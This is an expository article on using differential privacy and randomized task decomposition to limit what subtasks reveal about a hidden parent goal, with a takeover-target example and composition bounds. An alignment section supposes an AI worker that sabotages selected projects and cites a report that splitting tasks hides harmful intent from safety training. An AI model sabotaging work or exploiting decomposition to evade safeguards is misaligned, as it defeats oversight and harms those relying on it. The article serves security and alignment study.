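# Using differential privacy and randomized decomposition to limit what subtasks reveal about their purpose

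## How subtasks reveal their purpose, and what differential privacy promises

Task decomposition means splitting a large job into smaller pieces that different people or programs can do separately. The *decomposer* knows the overall job (the *parent goal*), hands out the pieces and puts the answers together. The *worker*, a person or an AI model, does the pieces. The *subtask stream* is everything one worker sees of the parent goal over time: the wording, order, number and timing of the subtasks.

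A decomposer sometimes has reason to keep the parent goal from the worker. Even if the instructions omit the goal, a worker who sees enough subtasks can often guess it. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework developed for publishing statistics about a database without exposing the people in it, can quantify how much the subtasks reveal. To keep that amount small, the decomposer has to choose its subtasks partly at random.

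Many AI systems already split work this way, though usually not for secrecy. *SmoothAgent* (2026), a paper on running AI agents more efficiently, describes how a main agent writes an instruction for a subtask and hands it to a sub-agent, which starts in a clean context with its own standing instructions and tools. The sub-agent receives the instruction but not the main agent's history. However, a company that hosts all the sub-agents could see every instruction in the job.

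### Ten look-ups about a takeover target

Suppose a firm has secretly chosen one of 100 companies as a takeover target. It needs ten facts before it can make an offer, and it sends ten look-ups to an outside researcher. The researcher has the list of 100 and knows that the target is on it. The firm takes care never to name the target. If the list consists of makers of consumer goods in northern Europe, the job might go as follows, with invented counts:

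| Look-up | Companies it fits on its own | Companies that fit every look-up so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Price of aluminium sheet since 2021 | 48 | 48 |
| 2. Pension obligations usual in Belgian manufacturing | 41 | 22 |
| 3. Permits for drawing groundwater in Flanders | 37 | 13 |
| 4. Rail freight rates from Antwerp to Poland | 52 | 8 |
| 5. Taxes on sugar in food and drink | 30 | 5 |
| 6. Usual length of supermarket own-label contracts | 44 | 3 |
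| 7. Electricity prices for large users in Belgium | 42 | 3 |
| 8. Rules on deposits for returned packaging | 35 | 2 |
| 9. Interest rates on loans to family-owned firms | 46 | 1 |
| 10. Rents for refrigerated warehouses | 39 | 1 |

A lawyer reviewing these subtasks one at a time would have no reason to stop any of them, since even the narrowest fits 30 companies. By the ninth, though, the researcher can combine the answers to identify the company.

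Singling out one company in 100 takes about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100), and a look-up that fits half the list supplies one bit. If every look-up fitted a random half of the companies, about 12 of the 99 wrong ones would still fit after three look-ups, and on average fewer than one would after seven. After ten the average is 0.1. Real look-ups narrow the list more slowly because they overlap: the Belgian electricity question adds nothing once the researcher has seen the one about Belgian pensions. But ten look-ups leave room for a good deal of overlap.

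Lawyers and intelligence analysts know this as the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies it in AI research agents that combine a company's private documents with web searches, where an observer sees only the searches. In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at the grocer Lee's Market. Its third search is on another subject but contains the figure 15%. The observer infers that the grocer's online traffic grew 15%, which none of the searches states. Models of every family and size in the study leaked private information through their searches.

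### Why keep the purpose from the worker

The obvious reason to hide a subtask's purpose is confidentiality. If word of the takeover gets out, the target's share price rises and rival bidders appear. Even if the researcher is honest, the news can leak through a careless remark or a stolen log file.

Another reason comes from AI alignment research and concerns how the worker behaves. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or models can solve hard problems by splitting them into self-contained pieces that someone could solve without knowing the larger problem. Iterated amplification, a training method, relies on such splitting. OpenAI says that a person who cannot do or judge a whole task can still name the parts of a piece of it. For example, "defend a collection of servers and routers" becomes separate questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two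 might interact.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a safety argument from this in the essay *universality and security amplification*. He worried about "attacks", sequences of messages that make a normally cooperative agent stop cooperating. If every attack has at least some minimum complexity, and a group can break every query into pieces simpler than that, then no member of the group ever receives an attack.

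For this to work, a subquery has to be simpler than the query it came from. Christiano measures the complexity of a query by how improbable it is under a random process, which half the time picks a larger query and then one of that query's N subqueries. A subquery that could have come from many parents is fairly probable, and so fairly simple. For example, "When did this event happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. The subquery is simpler than its parent as long as no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of possible parents. With 16 subqueries that is 1/32, so each subquery has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

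The argument works only if the parent is hard to guess from a single piece. The takeover look-ups meet this condition. With ten of them the threshold is 1/20, and if all 100 companies are equally likely targets, even the sugar-tax question gives the researcher only a 1/30 chance of guessing right. But the ten look-ups together identify the company, so Christiano's condition offers some protection against a worker who sees one piece and none against a worker who sees the whole stream.

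The local-view argument about attacks also applies to a worker that would sabotage only some projects, because the worker must first recognise which project it is working on. A worker that sees only a question about groundwater permits cannot tailor its answer to a takeover it does not know about, though it could still give bad answers to everyone. Christiano also concedes that well-behaved pieces can add up to a badly behaved whole, and he expects a better measure of complexity to replace the one in the essay.

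An experiment with an early language model gives some support for the mechanism. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave a model of the Claude 1.3 generation 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and also measured how far its accuracy fell when the prompt contained something misleading, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the model reasoned step by step in one pass, by 16.0 points when it split the question into subquestions but answered them all in the same context, and by 3.6 points when it answered each subquestion in a fresh context. Splitting alone didn't help, so the gain seems to come from the isolation. Ordinary accuracy was lower with isolated subquestions, at 81.8% against 86.0% for step-by-step reasoning. This evidence is suggestive at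 best, because a misleading hint is much cruder than a worker with motives of its own.

Hiding the purpose also stops a worker from noticing a harmful goal. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that splitting tasks into subtasks can obscure a user's intent enough for a model's safety training to fail.

### The definition

Differential privacy began with a trusted curator who holds a database with one row per person and answers an analyst's queries. The curator's problem resembles the takeover firm's. An analyst may ask how many of a hospital's patients have diabetes, and then how many patients other than Mr Weber have it. Each answer is a count over thousands of people, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr Weber has diabetes. Refusing the second query doesn't fully solve the problem, because a refusal can also reveal information.

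Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of the 2006 conference paper that introduced the definition, put the condition on the process that generates the answers. A *mechanism* M is a procedure, usually a randomized one, that takes a database and produces an output. Two databases are *neighbours* if they differ in one person's row. In the form now in common use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

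Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own coin flips. When δ = 0, no output is more than e^ε times as likely with Mr Weber's real row in the database as with another row in its place. The condition also holds with x and x′ exchanged, so no output is less than e^−ε times as likely either. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical and the output carries no information about the row. The probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5, which is a weak guarantee.

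The δ allows for a small chance of failure, which is risky because the failure can be full disclosure. Dwork and colleagues consider a mechanism that publishes each person's record in full with some small probability. This mechanism doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε when δ = 0, but it looks safe by an average-case measure of distance because any one person is unlikely to be exposed. Similarly, a decomposer might produce streams that look the same for every target, except that in one job out of 1,000 it pastes the target's name into a look-up. It would still satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than any chance of outright disclosure that the firm would accept.

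A mechanism without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it produces the same output for every input. If the firm has one fixed list of look-ups for each company, and the lists for two companies differ, then the first list has probability 1 under one target and 0 under the other. No value of ε allows that difference, however blandly the look-ups are worded.

### Randomized response

Randomized response, the standard example of differential privacy, is four decades older than the definition. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) recounts that Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on sensitive matters, to get honest answers by letting respondents plausibly deny them.

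In a common version, the respondent flips a coin out of the interviewer's sight. On tails the respondent tells the truth. On heads the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. The answer is then truthful three times in four: half the time because the first coin demanded it, and another quarter of the time because the second coin happened to agree with the truth. So

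Pr["yes" | truth is yes] / Pr["yes" | truth is no] = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3

and the same ratio holds for "no" with the roles exchanged. The mechanism satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, that is ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and δ = 0. For any other ε, the respondent should tell the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that under such a bound, an attacker who starts out 50% sure of something can end up at most 75% sure. These figures correspond to ε = ln 3, which lets even odds rise to at most three to one.

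The interviewer can still estimate how many people would truthfully say yes, because the rules of the coin flips are known. If that fraction is p, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. With 350 yes answers from 1,000 people, the estimate of p is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%. The noise raises the standard error to about 3 percentage points, from about 1.3 with truthful answers. A larger sample can restore that accuracy. The takeover firm can't use this method because it has only one secret, so there are no other answers to average it with.

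### Why a cleverer worker does not break the bound

Anything that someone computes from the output of a differentially private mechanism is itself differentially private, with the same ε and δ. This is the post-processing rule, and the proof takes a few lines. Let g be any function of the output, and let S be any set of conclusions that g might produce. Let T be the set of all outputs that g turns into a conclusion in S. Then

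Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(x′)) ∈ S] + δ

If g flips coins of its own, the inequality holds for each way they might fall, and so it holds on average.

This rule is the main attraction of differential privacy for hiding a parent goal. A test against today's best guesser shows only what that guesser can do, and next year's model may do better on the same log file. The bound holds for both, and Dwork and colleagues allow the adversary unlimited computing power. The bound also holds if the worker already knows a lot, but it limits only what the stream adds, so it cannot hide a target's name that the worker has learned elsewhere.

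The rule applies as long as the later analysis has no further access to the secret. A second batch of look-ups about the same target is a new release, and its privacy loss adds to the first batch's.

### The parent goal in place of the data

Nothing in the inequality requires x to be a database. Dwork and colleagues describe differential privacy as a family of definitions, one for each choice of possible inputs and of a distance between them. They also state it for a whole transcript of messages between two parties. To carry it over to subtasks, let the possible inputs be the *candidate goals*, meaning the parent goals that the worker considers possible, and count any two of them as neighbours. The mechanism M is now the decomposer's randomized procedure for issuing subtasks. The requirement is that, for any two candidate goals g and g′ and every set S of subtask streams,

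Pr[M(g) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(g′) ∈ S] + δ

| In a private database | In task decomposition |
|---|---|
| The database | The parent goal |
| The curator | The decomposer |
| Two databases that differ in one row | Any two candidate goals |
| The published answers | The subtask stream |
| The analyst, who may snoop | The worker, who may guess |

No published theorem appears to cover exactly this setting, so the assumptions behind each borrowed result need checking. Pufferfish privacy, a relative of differential privacy, comes close. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* that Pufferfish protects named secrets, such as "Bob has cancer", while ordinary differential privacy protects one person's record. Under Pufferfish, an observer's odds on one secret over another can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. When the stream depends only on the parent goal and the decomposer's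 coin flips, the two definitions give the same inequality. They can differ when other private facts also shape the stream, and the paper constructs a mechanism that leaks nothing by the Pufferfish measure in one run but can expose the whole database after two.

Hiding the parent goal from a worker is easier in one respect than protecting a database. The analyst who might snoop on a database also receives the answers, so a mechanism with ε = 0 is useless because its output doesn't depend on the data. A worker, however, doesn't need to learn the parent goal. The firm could send the ten look-ups for every one of the 100 companies, always in the same order, and keep the ten answers it wants. This gives ε = 0 and full accuracy, but requires 1,000 look-ups instead of 10.

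A scheme that takes less work is easy to get wrong. Suppose only two companies remain, a brewer and a dairy, and the firm needs the price of either hops or milk. It uses randomized response, asking the right question with probability 3/4 and the wrong one with probability 1/4, which gives ε = ln 3 for that one question. The firm knows when it has asked the wrong question, so it would naturally repeat the random choice until it asks the right one. But then the last question is always about hops for the brewer and milk for the dairy, so the worker can identify the company from that question alone.

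## Deciding what is secret, from whom, and how a bound limits guessing

The hops-and-milk scheme failed because the firm limited only what a single question could reveal, and the worker also saw the repeats. A value of ε means little until the decomposer specifies which parent goals the worker might consider, which of them must be hard to tell apart, and exactly what the worker sees.

The right choices differ from job to job. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on hiding prompt content from the companies that run language models. More than three-quarters proposed a method meant for every use of a model, and more than half did not discuss how their method might fail. Ganesh and colleagues argue that no all-purpose tool can combine strong protection, accuracy and low cost in every setting.

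### The list of candidate goals

The takeover firm's list has 100 companies, and any bound covers only comparisons between companies on the list. If the real target is missing, the firm has no guarantee. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) makes this criticism of an earlier scheme that hid a phone user's location among a fixed set of places.

Adding implausible companies to the list doesn't help either. If the researcher knows the firm can afford only 20 of the 100 companies, the other 80 don't make guessing harder, and the firm should use 20 in its calculations. Similarly, in location privacy, dummy locations work only if the attacker finds them as plausible as the real one.

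Whatever all the candidates have in common is not secret. Every entry on the firm's list is a takeover, so the researcher may learn that a takeover is coming even at ε = 0. To hide that, the firm has to add to the list other projects that could need the same facts, such as a market study or a supply contract.

When a parent goal is a quantity, a close guess can do as much harm as a correct one. In *Private Sequential Learning*, Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018) consider a firm that surveys customers at a series of test prices to find the most profitable one. A competitor who takes part in the surveys sees the test prices and tries to infer which price the firm will settle on. The competitor succeeds if its estimate is close enough, so the model has to specify how close that is.

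### Which goals must look alike

The strictest choice is to apply the same ε to every pair of candidates, as in the earlier inequality for parent goals. This is *local differential privacy*. The name comes from surveys like Warner's, where people randomise their own answers because they don't trust the collector. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, point out that the local and ordinary versions differ only in which inputs count as neighbours. Here the worker is the untrusted collector, and the parent goal is like a database with a single row.

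Making every pair equally hard to distinguish can give more protection than the decomposer needs. *DISTA-LP* (2026), a paper on designing privacy mechanisms, gives the example of a text in which "cancer" must be hard to distinguish from "pizza". Meeting this requirement can take so much randomness that the text becomes useless.

*Metric privacy* relaxes the requirement for goals that are far apart. The decomposer chooses a distance d(g, g′) between goals and requires

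Pr[M(g) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(g, g′)) · Pr[M(g′) ∈ S]

Andrés and colleagues developed this for a person in Paris who wants a list of nearby restaurants. The phone reports a randomly shifted location, so the service can tell that the person is in Paris rather than London, but not where in the 7th arrondissement they are.

Suppose the takeover firm's list has ten industries with ten companies each. The firm might put two companies in the same industry at distance 1 and two in different industries at distance 5. With ε = 1 per unit of distance, a stream could be up to 2.7 times as likely under one brewer as under another, and up to 148 times as likely under a brewer as under a toymaker. These distances make sense only if the firm doesn't mind revealing the industry. They also need a stated scale, as *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) notes, because doubling them all has the same effect as doubling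 ε.

Pufferfish privacy, introduced earlier, lets the decomposer protect particular facts about the goal. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) describes a company that wants to publish the average salary in each department while hiding whether more than a certain number of employees got a raise. The company specifies the secrets, the pairs of secrets that must be hard to tell apart, and the beliefs an observer might start with (the *priors*). The bound compares the probability of an output under each secret in a pair, averaged over everything else according to the prior.

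That averaging can understate what a question reveals. Suppose the takeover firm wants to hide only whether its target is a brewer or a dairy, and it asks about export licences whenever the target is large. If half the brewers and half the dairies are large, and the worker thinks each company is equally likely to be the target, the question doesn't help the worker tell brewers from dairies, so ε = 0. But a worker who has heard that no large dairy is for sale can conclude from the question that the target is a brewer. The bound covers this worker only if the firm included that belief among its priors.

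Ordinary differential privacy avoids the problem by placing almost no restriction on the priors (*Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, 2025). The all-pairs bound is the safer starting point when the decomposer can't list what a worker knows.

### What the worker sees

The subtask stream includes more than the text of the questions. In the takeover job, any of these could expose the target:

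| Part of the stream | How it could expose the target |
|---|---|
| Wording | A look-up copies a phrase from the target's annual report |
| Order | The firm starts with water permits only when the target is a brewer |
| Number | Companies with a pension fund need twelve look-ups, others ten |
| Timing | A question arrives an hour after the target publishes its results |
| Retries | The firm stops repeating a question once it has the fact it needs |
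| The worker's own answers | The firm follows up one answer and ignores the rest |

The set S in the definition has to range over all of this together, as *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) defines local privacy over a whole transcript.

The worker's answers need care because many models leave them out. In the main model of Tsitsiklis and colleagues, the adversary sees the questions but not the replies, whereas a worker writes the replies. Another of their examples fits a worker better. In it, a database supplies facts about several functions, and only the person asking knows how much weight each function carries in the total to be maximised. Similarly, the takeover researcher knows the facts but not why they matter.

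A worker's answers can also influence which subtasks come next. A dishonest researcher could report that Flanders has stopped issuing groundwater permits and wait to see whether the firm asks about alternatives. The bound therefore has to hold for every way the worker might answer. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) proves that observers who choose their own inputs gain nothing by choosing at random, so it is enough to check each fixed way of answering.

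The decomposer should also assume that the worker knows its method. Tsitsiklis and colleagues give their adversary the full strategy, including the probability of every random choice, and withhold only the outcomes. This is sensible for a decomposer that runs the same program on many jobs, since employees leave and code leaks. The random draws have to stay secret, because a worker who obtained the seed of the random number generator could rerun the program for all 100 companies and see which one reproduces the stream.

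### Why protecting each subtask separately is not enough

Software for differential privacy usually takes a table of records as input. A decomposer might store its ten look-ups as ten rows and guarantee that replacing any one row changes the probability of what the worker sees by a factor of at most e^ε. This protects the content of each look-up, but all ten depend on the target. If nine of the rows still point to a Belgian drinks company, replacing the tenth does very little to hide the target.

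Changing one target's look-ups into another's can take ten replacements. Each replacement contributes a factor of up to e^ε, so the guarantee for the target is only e^(10ε). So a row-by-row guarantee with ε = 1 gives the parent goal a guarantee of only ε = 10.

Bai and colleagues describe a similar weakness in medical databases, where removing one patient's record doesn't hide that patient's infectious disease if the records of infected relatives remain. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that records are independent in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, and warn that the usual guarantee fails when they are not. Subtasks that serve one parent goal are never independent in this sense, so the decomposer has to protect the goal itself.

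### From ε to the chance of a right guess

Suppose the all-pairs bound holds with δ = 0, and let s be the stream that the worker received. Bayes' rule says that, for any two candidate goals g and g′,

Pr[g | s] / Pr[g′ | s] = (Pr[s | g] / Pr[s | g′]) × (Pr[g] / Pr[g′])

The left side is the worker's odds on g over g′ after seeing the stream (the *posterior odds*), and the last factor is the odds beforehand (the *prior odds*). The definition limits the factor between them to at most e^ε, so the posterior odds are at most e^ε times the prior odds.

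Now suppose that there are K equally likely goals, so that all the prior odds are 1. Let q be the probability that the worker gives to its best guess after seeing the stream. Each of the other K − 1 goals must keep a probability of at least e^(−ε)·q. The probabilities add up to 1, so q + (K − 1)·e^(−ε)·q ≤ 1, and therefore

q ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

This gives the following limits on the guess probability:

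| Equally likely goals | Before the stream | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 23% | 69% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 2.0% | 13% | 96% |

With 100 companies, ε = 1 is a strong guarantee and ε = 5 is a poor one. The ε = 10 left over from the row-by-row scheme gives almost no protection.

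No tighter bound is possible from ε and K alone, because randomized response reaches this one. *Bayes Security* (2020) describes a version for many secrets, which reports the true secret with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If the firm used this mechanism, it would send the ten look-ups for whichever company the mechanism picked. A worker who guessed that company would be right at exactly the maximum rate given in the table. At ε = 1, though, the firm would get the look-ups it needs in only about one in 37 jobs.

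The same kind of calculation works for metric privacy. With the distances chosen above, the worker can become at most 20% sure of the company and at most 94% sure of the industry. If ε = 1 applied to every pair, those limits would be 2.7% and 23%.

A positive δ makes little difference to the average. Let S_g be the set of streams after which the worker guesses g. For every other goal g′, the definition gives Pr[S_g | g] ≤ e^ε·Pr[S_g | g′] + δ. Adding these inequalities over all pairs, and using the fact that the worker makes one guess per stream, gives an average guess probability of at most

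(e^ε + (K − 1)·δ) / (e^ε + K − 1)

which is less than δ above the earlier limit. A particular stream can still give the target away completely.

Saeidian and colleagues explain that the worst-case chance of exceeding ε, which people often take to be δ, is at least the smallest δ that satisfies the definition and can be much larger. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) illustrate the gap with a manager who thinks it 50% likely that a certain employee gave a negative answer in a staff survey. If the published counts satisfy ε = 0.1 with δ = 0, the manager's belief must stay between 48% and 52%. With δ = one in ten million, Kazan and colleagues guarantee this range with 99% probability, not the 99.99999% expected if δ were the chance of failure.

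### What the worker already knows

Workers rarely think all the candidates equally likely. For a goal with prior probability p, the limit becomes

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

Swanberg and colleagues prove a more general form of this bound for attacks on several records at once. With a single secret, their assumption that records are independent isn't needed. When p = 1/K, the formula reduces to the earlier one, so the table also covers unequal priors. For example, the row for ten goals applies to any goal that the worker already thinks is 10% likely.

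Suppose a newspaper reports that the target is a brewer, and five of the 100 companies are brewers. The researcher's chance of guessing right is 20% before the first look-up. The stream can raise it to 40% at ε = 1 and to 83% at ε = 3. The guarantee still holds, because the odds grow by at most e^ε, but they start much higher.

Kazan and colleagues calculate that a worker's confidence can rise most when the prior is 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 1, it can rise from 38% to 62%, and at ε = 3 from 18% to 82%. The possible increase, in percentage points, is therefore larger for a worker with a moderately strong suspicion than for one who knows nothing or is nearly certain.

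A decomposer can turn the formula around to choose ε. To keep the guess probability at or below q for a worker who starts at p, it needs

e^ε ≤ (q / (1 − q)) × ((1 − p) / p)

If the firm accepts a 10% chance of a right guess and all 100 companies are plausible, it can use ε = 2.4. If only 20 are plausible, ε has to fall to 0.75. If the newspaper has already narrowed the list to five brewers, no ε can meet the 10% limit, because a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

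*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) suggests a similar procedure for statistical agencies. The agency decides how large an increase in the odds it would tolerate at each starting point, then uses the smallest ε that any of these limits requires. For example, it might accept a tenfold increase from odds of 0.1 but only a doubling from odds of 1. The doubling is the tighter limit and requires an ε of about 0.7. The paper's odds compare a person's exposure inside and outside a dataset, but the method also applies to the odds a worker assigns to a parent goal.

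Outside knowledge about the target changes only the prior, but knowledge about the decomposer's random choices is more dangerous because the bound assumes the worker doesn't have it. For example, if a worker has a colleague's copy of another batch of look-ups, that batch counts as part of the stream the worker sees, not as part of the prior.

### Average bits and a cap on guessing

Other measures of leakage can rank the same schemes differently. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits that the stream reveals about the goal. It equals H(G) − H(G | S), where H(G) is the worker's uncertainty about the goal before seeing the stream and H(G | S) is the average uncertainty afterward. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, explain this uncertainty as the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer would need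 to pin down the secret. For 100 equally likely companies, H(G) is the 6.6 bits calculated earlier.

Here are four schemes for the takeover job, assuming equally likely targets:

| Scheme | Average bits revealed | Average guess probability | Smallest ε with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stream for every company | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Randomized response over 100 batches | 0.48 | 17% | 3 |
| Same stream, but names the target in one job in eight | 0.83 | 13% | none |
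| One of two look-ups, each fitting half the list | 1 | 2% | none |

The last scheme reveals the most information on average but gives the worker one of the lowest chances of guessing right. The third scheme adapts an example that Mestel uses to criticise mutual information, in which a system reveals its whole secret one time in eight. The system looks largely secure by that measure because seven-eighths of the uncertainty remains on average, but a worker who gets only one chance to guess cares about the one job in eight that reveals the secret.

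Average leakage can also be low when a subtask fully reveals a rare goal. Suppose a consultancy runs 1,000 ordinary projects for every takeover, and only takeovers involve a question about merger law. That question reveals about 0.01 bits on average, but a worker who sees it knows the project is a takeover. Alvim and colleagues use a similar construction to show that mutual information can approach zero while ε grows without limit.

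A bound can directly cap the probability that the worker guesses the secret. Tsitsiklis and colleagues require that the adversary's chance of getting close to the secret number be at most 1/L, whichever questions it has seen. A 10% cap that applies to every stream separately rules out naming the target even once. A 15% cap on the average would still allow the scheme that names the target in one job in eight.

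Such a cap can still let a lot of information leak. Three look-ups that each halve the list reveal 3 bits and leave the worker with about an 8% chance of guessing correctly, so they meet the 10% cap but would exceed a one-bit limit. How the remaining candidates are counted also matters. Tsitsiklis and colleagues reject the distance between the lowest and highest remaining values as a measure of uncertainty, because two narrow ranges far apart still give the adversary an even chance of picking the right one.

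The cap allows these look-ups but the ε bound does not, because each look-up rules out half the companies. Ruling out a company may be all the worker wants, for example if it owns shares in that company. The worker may also have outside knowledge. If a rumour has narrowed the list to two companies and a look-up fits only one of them, the worker knows the target, even though the firm had calculated a guess probability of 2%. With ε = 1, the same worker could be at most 73% sure.

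For a given list and prior, ε limits the probability of a correct guess, but it doesn't determine what level of risk is acceptable. At ε = 5, all 100 companies remain possible, yet the worker may be 60% sure of one of them, which a 10% cap would forbid. *Differential Privacy* (Alvim, 2011) shows that differential privacy implies a tight limit on a logarithmic measure of how much the output improves a guess, but that such a limit doesn't imply differential privacy.

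Tsitsiklis and colleagues chose a cap because preventing one particular inference takes fewer extra queries than preventing every inference. They recommend differential privacy when it isn't clear in advance what the adversary wants to know. A firm that trusts its list and knows what the researcher has heard could reasonably use a cap. Otherwise it should fix ε for all pairs and calculate the guess probability for the best-informed worker it can imagine.

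## Adding up leakage over many subtasks

The guessing limits above apply to a whole stream. But a decomposer usually chooses its subtasks one at a time, and each choice has its own ε. *Composition* rules combine these values into a total.

Suppose a longer version of the takeover job has 1,000 look-ups. At each step the list is split at random into two halves, and the firm can send one of two look-ups, each more useful if the target is in a particular half. The firm sends the one that suits its target with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), as in randomized response. With ε = 0.1 that probability is 52.5%. A single look-up then can't raise the researcher's chance of guessing the target from 1% to more than 1.1%, but the researcher sees all 1,000.

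### Basic composition

Suppose the firm makes a fresh random choice for each look-up. The probability of a whole stream is then the product of the probabilities of its parts. For any two candidate goals g and g′,

Pr[s₁, …, s_T | g] / Pr[s₁, …, s_T | g′] ≤ e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) · … · e^(ε_T) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)

This is *basic composition*, and Steinke (2022) proves it the same way in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. The losses add, so T subtasks with the same ε have a total of Tε. The δs also add, so 1,000 look-ups with δ = 10⁻⁶ each give the job a δ of 0.001.

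At ε = 0.1 per look-up, the total for the long job's 1,000 look-ups is 100, which is too large to rule anything out. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that no smaller total holds for every mechanism. Suppose a brewer and a dairy fell in opposite halves of the list every time. A stream in which all 1,000 look-ups suited the brewer would then be e^100 times as likely if the target were the brewer as if it were the dairy. But even if the brewer is the target, the chance of such a stream is about 10⁻²⁸⁰.

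### Why the total can grow with the square root of T

If the firm ignores such unlikely streams, it can prove a much smaller bound on the total leakage. The *privacy loss* of a look-up is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the real target and its probability under some other company. For the brewer and the dairy, the loss is +0.1 when the look-up suits the brewer and −0.1 when it suits the dairy. Look-ups suit the dairy 47.5% of the time, so most of the evidence cancels out.

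Steinke shows that for any mechanism with privacy parameter ε, the loss averages at most ε²/2 and has a variance of at most ε². The average can't reach ε, because every possible look-up would then be e^ε times as likely under the brewer as under the dairy, and the brewer's probabilities would add up to more than 1.

Over T subtasks, the average total loss is at most Tε²/2, with a standard deviation of at most ε√T. The total behaves like a random walk with a slight drift. For 1,000 look-ups at ε = 0.1, these bounds are 5 and 3.2, far below the worst-case total of Tε = 100.

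*Advanced composition* turns this into a guarantee. In the form given by *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), T subtasks that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (ε′, Tδ + δ′)-private, where

ε′ = ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1)

The decomposer chooses δ′, the extra probability allowed for unusual streams that leak more than the bound. The first term is the standard deviation ε√T multiplied by √(2 ln(1/δ′)), a factor of about 5.3 when δ′ = 10⁻⁶. The second term, which covers the drift, is roughly Tε². It grows in proportion to T but stays small as long as ε is small. The total then grows roughly with √T, so quadrupling the number of subtasks roughly doubles it.

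For 1,000 look-ups and 100 equally likely companies, the two theorems give:

| ε per look-up | Basic total | Advanced total, δ′ = 10⁻⁶ | Guess limit, basic | Guess limit, advanced | Actual average in the two-look-up scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 27 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 20% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 | 99.6% | 5.6% | about 1.5% |

At ε = 0.1, advanced composition cuts the total from 100 to 27, but this makes no practical difference because either total could let an observer become nearly certain of the subtasks' purpose. At ε = 0.01, it lowers the total enough to make an otherwise useless guarantee good.

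The last column shows how often a researcher would be right by picking the company that matches the most look-ups, which is the best strategy here. These rates are well below the limits, partly because the limits also have to cover better-informed workers. If a rumour had already narrowed the list to two companies, the same 1,000 look-ups at ε = 0.1 would raise the researcher's chance of being right from 50% to about 87%.

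Advanced composition doesn't help with short jobs. With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, it gives a smaller total than basic composition only after about 30 subtasks. For ten look-ups at ε = 0.1, the basic total is 1.0 and the advanced total is 1.8. Advanced composition also helps only when ε is small. At ε = 1, its drift term alone adds 1.7 per subtask, while basic composition adds 1.

The formula isn't the tightest available either. Steinke proves a version with ½Tε² as the second term, which lowers the 27 in the table to 22. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) reports comparisons in which advanced composition gives totals 30–40% above the best possible.

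The firm's earlier limit, a 10% chance of a correct guess, allows a total ε of about 2.4. Over 1,000 look-ups, that allows 0.0024 for each under basic composition and about 0.014 under Steinke's version. Even at 0.014, the firm would send the look-up that suits its target only 50.3% of the time.

### One goal behind every subtask

*Group privacy* is the guarantee that remains when several entries of a database change together. If a mechanism protects each entry with parameter ε, it protects a group of k entries with parameter kε, so protecting each of the ten look-ups separately at ε = 1 gave the target a guarantee of only ε = 10. When one goal determines every subtask, the group is the whole stream of T subtasks, and the guarantee for the goal is Tε.

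Basic composition gives the same total as group privacy, but for a different reason. The square-root saving available under composition doesn't apply to group privacy, because it depends on T separate random choices whose losses partly cancel. Group privacy may involve only one random choice, which all T changed entries shift in the same direction.

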